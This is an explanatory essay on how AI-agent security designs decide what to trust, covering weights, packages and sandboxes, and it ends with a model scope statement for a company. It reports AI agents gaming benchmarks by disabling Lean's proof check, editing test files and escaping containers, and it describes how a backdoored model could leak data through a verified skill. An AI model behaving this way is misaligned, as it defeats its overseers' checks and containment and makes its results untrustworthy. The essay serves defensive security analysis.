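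The other four have different aims. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for detecting agents that cheat on benchmarks. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to check another model's reasoning for faulty steps, which a backdoor may have caused. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi and colleagues) runs each part of an agent in its own attested virtual machine. The fourth is Dehghantanha's survey of attacks.

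In the table, "trusted" means that the design's security depends on the component and the threat model states this. "Distrusted" means that the design should still work if the component is malicious. "Not named" means that the threat model doesn't classify the component as either.

| Threat model | Weights | Packages | Sandbox or host system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: Agent libOS | Output distrusted | Interpreter and approved modules trusted; package supply chain named only for the optional graphical interface | Host system trusted; no verified sandbox claimed |
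| Zhang and colleagues: AGATE | Output distrusted | Not named | Host's access controls trusted |
| Metere: skills | Attacks on weights excluded | Runtime program trusted; skills distrusted until verified | Not named |
| Microsoft: governance toolkit | Records of origin in scope | Tampering in scope | Escape in scope |
| Zheng and colleagues: BenchShield | Tested agent distrusted | Benchmark task's code mostly distrusted; the tool's own dependencies not named | Operating system and container runtime trusted |
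| Guo and colleagues: TraceGuard | Protected model distrusted; checking model trusted | Checking model's local environment trusted | Same as for packages |
| Abdollahi and colleagues: AgenTEE | Other parties distrust the model's provider; backdoors not named | Not named | Arm's hardware and firmware trusted |
| Dehghantanha: survey | Trusted, but output distrusted | Attacks in scope | Trusted, but escapes in scope |

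Most of these designs don't rely on the model's output. This is the best way to deal with weights, because the design works even if the model is malicious. Packages get much less attention. Only Microsoft and Dehghantanha treat malicious packages as a general threat, although attackers used them repeatedly in 2026.

Dehghantanha's survey treats weights as trusted and also describes an attacker who poisons them. The two are consistent, because a component that a system depends on is an attractive target. Trust can also depend on whose point of view the threat model takes. In AgenTEE, users trust the ordinary operating system on their own device, but the companies that supply the model and the agent don't.

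A design can still depend on a component left out of its list of trusted parts. AGATE runs inside a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, and relies on it to intercept tool calls and report approvals accurately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the rest of the harness "does not remove these dependencies".

### Testing the reasons for exclusion

A chain of checks can only continue forever, return to its starting point or stop at something unchecked. In practice a security design has to stop, so every design needs some assumptions. This doesn't show that any particular assumption is a good one.

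Mathematical proofs have this problem too. Zheng and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a formal model, to test their rules for a fair benchmark. They note that the result applies to the formal model, not the actual containers. They also describe an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language that checks proofs automatically. The agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that turned off Lean's central check. An isolated verifier rebuilt the project, accepted the proof and gave it full marks. It is normally reasonable to assume that Lean checks proofs correctly, but here the file being tested could turn off the check. A designer should therefore ask whether an attacker can make an assumption false before accepting it.

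Metere leaves out attacks on weights for another reason, calling them "orthogonal". Two problems are orthogonal if a solution to one works whatever happens with the other. That is true of part of Metere's design. If a skill is unverified, the runtime asks a person before any action it can't undo, whichever model proposed the action. But people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them, so the runtime doesn't ask about actions that a verified skill has declared.

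Suppose the company verifies a skill that uploads reports to a client's website. A backdoored model could use the skill to upload another client's spreadsheet there. The runtime would allow this because the skill declared both the action and the destination. Metere's correctness test wouldn't detect the leak either, because it only compares an agent's effects with the approved actions in a log. The company can therefore treat weights as a separate problem only while a person carefully reviews every irreversible action.

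Researchers leave some topics out of scope because they lack the expertise to cover them. A specialist in access control may know little about backdoors or GPU firmware, and a paper that tried to cover everything would probably cover much of it badly. This is a good reason to limit a paper's scope, but somebody else then has to do the remaining work. Zhang handles this well by stating that Agent libOS isn't a kernel-level sandbox. The paper advises operators who need stronger isolation to put risky components in containers, WebAssembly runtimes or small virtual machines.

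TraceGuard's main exclusion is poisoning of its own checking model, Qwen3-4B-Guard. It assumes that the user can guarantee the checker's integrity. Guo and colleagues study backdoors, so lack of expertise doesn't explain this exclusion. They distrust the protected model partly because organisations download models from sites such as Hugging Face, yet their checker is itself a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model. An attacker who had planted a backdoor in the original could hide the trigger in the reasoning that the checker reads, though fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor. The researchers tested an attacker who could see the checker's internal calculations, but not one who could change its weights.

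No test can show that model weights are free of backdoors, which is a better reason to distrust them than to leave them out of scope and assume they are safe. Agent libOS and BenchShield both allow for an attacker who controls what the model does. Distrusting a sandbox is harder because something has to contain the scripts, so the company relies on two different layers.

Exclusions can also make experiments easier to interpret. Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks on Agent libOS, which carried out 119 actions, none of them unauthorised. Without the separation between processes' stored data, 2 of 121 actions were unauthorised, and without the rule limiting new processes' permissions, 1 of 120 was. These comparisons are informative because the operating system and the Python interpreter worked normally throughout; a compromised interpreter could have produced any result.

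However, the zero result holds only under that condition. Even then, a random sample of that size would show zero failures about one time in 20 if the true failure rate were 2.5%. Zhang chose the tasks deliberately and warns that the result doesn't estimate the risk in other settings.

### How exclusions can mislead

An attacker can ignore the threat model and take the easiest route. For much of 2026, that was publishing packages with a stolen credential. A design that stops every malicious instruction but leaves malicious packages out of scope may therefore miss the more likely attack.

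Attacks left out of scope are sometimes rare, though. Zheng and colleagues trust the container runtime, even though some of the agents they studied attacked the system around the container. In 419 episodes of cheating across 178 benchmark task packages, they found escapes through the container's control system in at least two packages. Most agents found something easier, such as an exposed answer or a test file they could change. Running the verifier in a separate environment would have blocked each of four common kinds of cheating in 82% to 95% of the packages it affected.

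Trusting the container runtime looks reasonable for this collection. It may become less reasonable as benchmark designers close the easier routes, because the agents in OpenAI's test environment attacked the only exit they had.

An assumption may also be false in a particular installation without anyone noticing. Microsoft lists several ways to install its toolkit so that it controls nothing:

- If the operator loads no policy files, the toolkit allows every action.
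- In permissive mode, it also allows every action by default.
- If a developer registers a tool under an unexpected name, a rule written for the usual name doesn't apply.
- If a developer imports the toolkit but doesn't configure a policy, the agent may appear to be under control when it isn't.

The security firm Periculo identified these problems. The list shows how an assumption can fail, but not how often. Microsoft recommends the commands `agt doctor` and `agt audit` to check whether the toolkit is enforcing its policies.

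Other assumptions depend on the customer. AGATE needs an operator who sets limits that users can't change. Zhang and colleagues point out that this protection disappears if the operator and the user are the same person. AGATE can block an action only if the harness allows it. In some harnesses, it can only record the action for later inspection.

Several layers of defence may also depend on the same component. Agent libOS checks permissions and data flows separately, and keeps a record of what happened. A malicious model has to get past both checks, but a malicious package in the same Python process could disable both and then write a false record.

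The company has a similar weakness because its application verifies the model's signature, compares the installed packages with the lockfile, starts the sandboxes and writes the logs. One malicious startup hook could interfere with all four. The company should therefore run at least one of the checks, and keep a copy of the logs, on a machine that doesn't share the application's packages. Metere's design puts attackers who can alter the log out of scope, so anyone who uses it has to stop them by other means, which is another reason to store the logs separately.

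### Who is responsible for what is left

Suppliers also exclude risks, and although each exclusion may be reasonable, together they can leave some risks that nobody handles. PyTorch's security policy compares running an untrusted model to running untrusted code and recommends an isolated environment. Hugging Face's documentation on pickle scanning warns that the scans aren't foolproof and that users have to decide for themselves whether a file is safe. The company's row in the table shows what a typical first draft of its security statement might contain.

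| Party | What it tries to do | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Fix flaws in its own code, including ways around weights-only mode | Deciding which models to trust and isolating the others |
| Hugging Face | Scan uploaded files and remove malicious repositories | Deciding whether a particular file is safe to use |
| gVisor | Fix flaws that let a program escape | Choosing shared folders, controlling the network, limiting resources and preventing most side-channel leaks |
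| The company | Keep its promise to clients | "Flaws in third-party software" |

Suppose the company downloads a backdoored model that changes the totals in some spreadsheets. PyTorch loads the weights correctly, and Hugging Face's scanners find no malicious code because there is none. gVisor contains the scripts, which never try to escape. The client gets the wrong totals even though every party has done what it said it would, including the company, because its draft excludes third-party software.

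Each party's exclusions also leave risks to another party. PyTorch's developers advise users to rely on a sandbox, gVisor's developers rely on whoever runs it to configure it, and the company running it blames its suppliers in its draft. A contract can make a supplier pay for a failure but doesn't prevent it. Only the company knows how it has combined the components and what it has promised, so it has to assign each remaining risk to somebody or tell its clients that nobody covers it.

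### When a better defence stops helping

A simple calculation shows when the company should stop improving its main defence and start checking its assumptions. Let d be the chance that the defence fails in a given year even though all its assumptions hold. Let a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on be the chances that each assumption is false. If the company breaks its promise, either the defence failed by itself or at least one assumption was false. Therefore

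chance of a broken promise ≤ d + a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>

This holds even if the failures have a common cause, because adding the chances together can overstate the total but can't understate it.

**The following numbers are illustrative.** The defence is the sandbox, and the company makes four assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that it is false in a year |
|---|---|
| The application's packages aren't malicious | 2% |
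| The shared folders and network rules are correct | 1.5% |
| The provider's hardware and staff protect the machines | 1% |
| The tools used for checking work properly | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **5%** |

The next table keeps these assumptions the same and improves only the sandbox:

| Chance that the sandbox fails by itself | Upper limit on a broken promise | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | – |
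| 5% | 10% | 15 percentage points |
| 1% | 6% | 4 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.9 percentage points |

The last step makes the sandbox ten times as reliable but barely changes the total. Once the sandbox's failure rate is 1%, making it perfect would reduce the limit by only one percentage point, whereas reducing the risk from packages from 2% to 0.5% would reduce it by 1.5 points. Strengthening a defence can also make it harder to use. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, AGATE denied at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios.

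The upper limit is often close to the true figure when the probabilities are small. If all five failures in the 1% row are independent and any one would break the promise, the chance is about 5.9%, compared with a limit of 6%. If the failures tend to happen together, the chance is lower, but it can't fall below 2%, because a malicious package alone would break the promise.

If the threat model leaves out packages, a reader who adds up the risks would calculate a limit of 4% instead of 6%, even though packages still carry a 2% risk.

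The company won't have reliable estimates for most of these figures, so it should try a range. If the package risk is somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, the limit in the 1% row is between 4.5% and 9%. This uncertainty is much larger than anything the company could gain from a better sandbox, so learning more about its packages is probably a better use of its time.

### A scope statement for the company

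A client can't do much with a sentence such as "Supply-chain attacks are out of scope". The company should begin with the exact promise, because that determines which assumptions matter:

*No script that the agent runs can read another client's files or send data over the network.*

This promise doesn't cover the accuracy of the analyses, the availability of the service or the agent's other tools. The agent reads each script's printed output and could disclose it through a tool that does have network access. Most clients would probably assume the promise covered such disclosure, so the company has to mention the exception or restrict those tools as well.

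The company can then list its assumptions, with the evidence for each one:

| Assumption | Evidence | If it is false | Who checks it | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No script can escape from both gVisor and its virtual machine | Supported versions with known digests; the boundary tests pass | A script may reach other clients' files | Infrastructure engineer | After every security notice or change to the image, runtime, kernel or settings |
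| Each sandbox has one client's folder and no network connection | Settings of the running sandbox; tests with controls | A script can leak data without escaping | An engineer who didn't write the settings | After every change, and weekly by automatic test |
| The application's packages aren't malicious | Lockfile with digests, internal mirror and waiting period; attestations for some packages | An attacker may get every client's files and the stored credentials, and the sandbox won't help | Developer who approves updates to the mirror | At every update, and when a report names an installed package |
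| The provider's hardware and staff protect the machines | Attestation reports; list of the provider's processors; written answers about physical access | Someone may read clients' data in memory | Head of security | After a new hardware attack or firmware update, and when the contract comes up for renewal |
| The tools used for checking work properly | Digests computed on a separate machine | Any of the evidence above may be wrong | An engineer with no access to the build service | At every tool update, and every three months |

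The table omits the model weights because they matter only if the company also promises honest analyses. The evidence for that promise would be weak, since the publisher hasn't signed the model and a backdoor scan covers only some kinds of trigger. Until it has better evidence, the company should either have a person recalculate the important totals or not make the promise.

The statement also needs a rule for missing evidence. Zheng and colleagues' BenchShield marks runs with missing or contradictory evidence "Inconclusive", as it did for 18 of 144 runs in one test. They found that none of the six isolation measures they studied prevented cheating when a verifier treated a crash as a pass. The company should treat a missing test result as a failed test. If nobody has run the boundary tests since the last kernel update, it should stop running clients' scripts until somebody does.

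Clients need a shorter version, without the names of staff or the exact software versions:

*Our AI agent's scripts run in an isolated environment, with access to one client's files and no network connection. This protection depends on our software packages, our cloud provider and the isolation software. We check all three, but we can't guarantee them. The protection doesn't cover the agent's other tools, and we don't promise that every analysis is correct.*

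The company should review both versions whenever it gives the agent a new tool. An email tool, for example, would let the agent send out a script's results, and none of the five assumptions covers that.
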